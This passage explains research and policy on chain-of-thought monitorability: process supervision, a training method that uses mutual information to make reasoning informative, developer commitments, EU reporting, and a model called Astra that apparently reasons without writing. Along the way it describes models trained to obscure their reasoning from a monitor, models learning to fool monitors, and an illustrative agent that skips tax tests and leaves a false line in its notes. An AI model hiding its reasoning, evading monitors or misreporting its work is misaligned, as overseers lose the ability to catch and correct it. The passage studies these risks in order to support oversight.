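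This policy gives up the benefits that training on the reasoning can have. In *process supervision*, a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says process supervision can improve safety, and that further research may show it to be the right choice even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

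Another approach is to train models to be more monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training, developed with two colleagues, that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

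Here R is the reasoning, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the web shop's agent runs the tax tests in half of its sessions. Before reading the reasoning, an auditor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it ran them. If the reasoning always shows whether it did, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit, but if the reasoning reads the same either way, the mutual information is 0.

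This method needs neither a monitor nor examples that people have labelled as good or bad. Bakker and Anwar argue that it therefore avoids the usual danger of training against a monitor, that the model learns to fool it. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

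The results are encouraging, but reasoning can predict an output perfectly without revealing what caused it. If the shop's agent wrote "I'll skip the tax tests" every time it skipped them, the mutual information would be as high as possible, even if the agent never mentioned the false line in its notes. The auditor would know what the agent was about to do and could stop it, but wouldn't know why. The training also makes a model more likely to write useful reasoning but doesn't make writing necessary, because the model can still solve the same problems without it. Damage that researchers caused on purpose may also be easier to repair than whatever happened to Astra.

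Developers could also agree on limits. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked them to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the paper's authors included Pachocki and people at Redwood Research, where one of Astra's most prominent critics works. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW notes that inputs and outputs are also what would be left if models stopped reasoning in text.

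In its report on Astra, OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. The commentary criticizes this commitment as vague and calls on OpenAI to name the limit. draganover suggests that every leading developer follow OpenAI in publishing how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of problem they can solve without writing. Outsiders could check this, and an auditor could use it to estimate which of an agent's tasks still require its model to write anything down.
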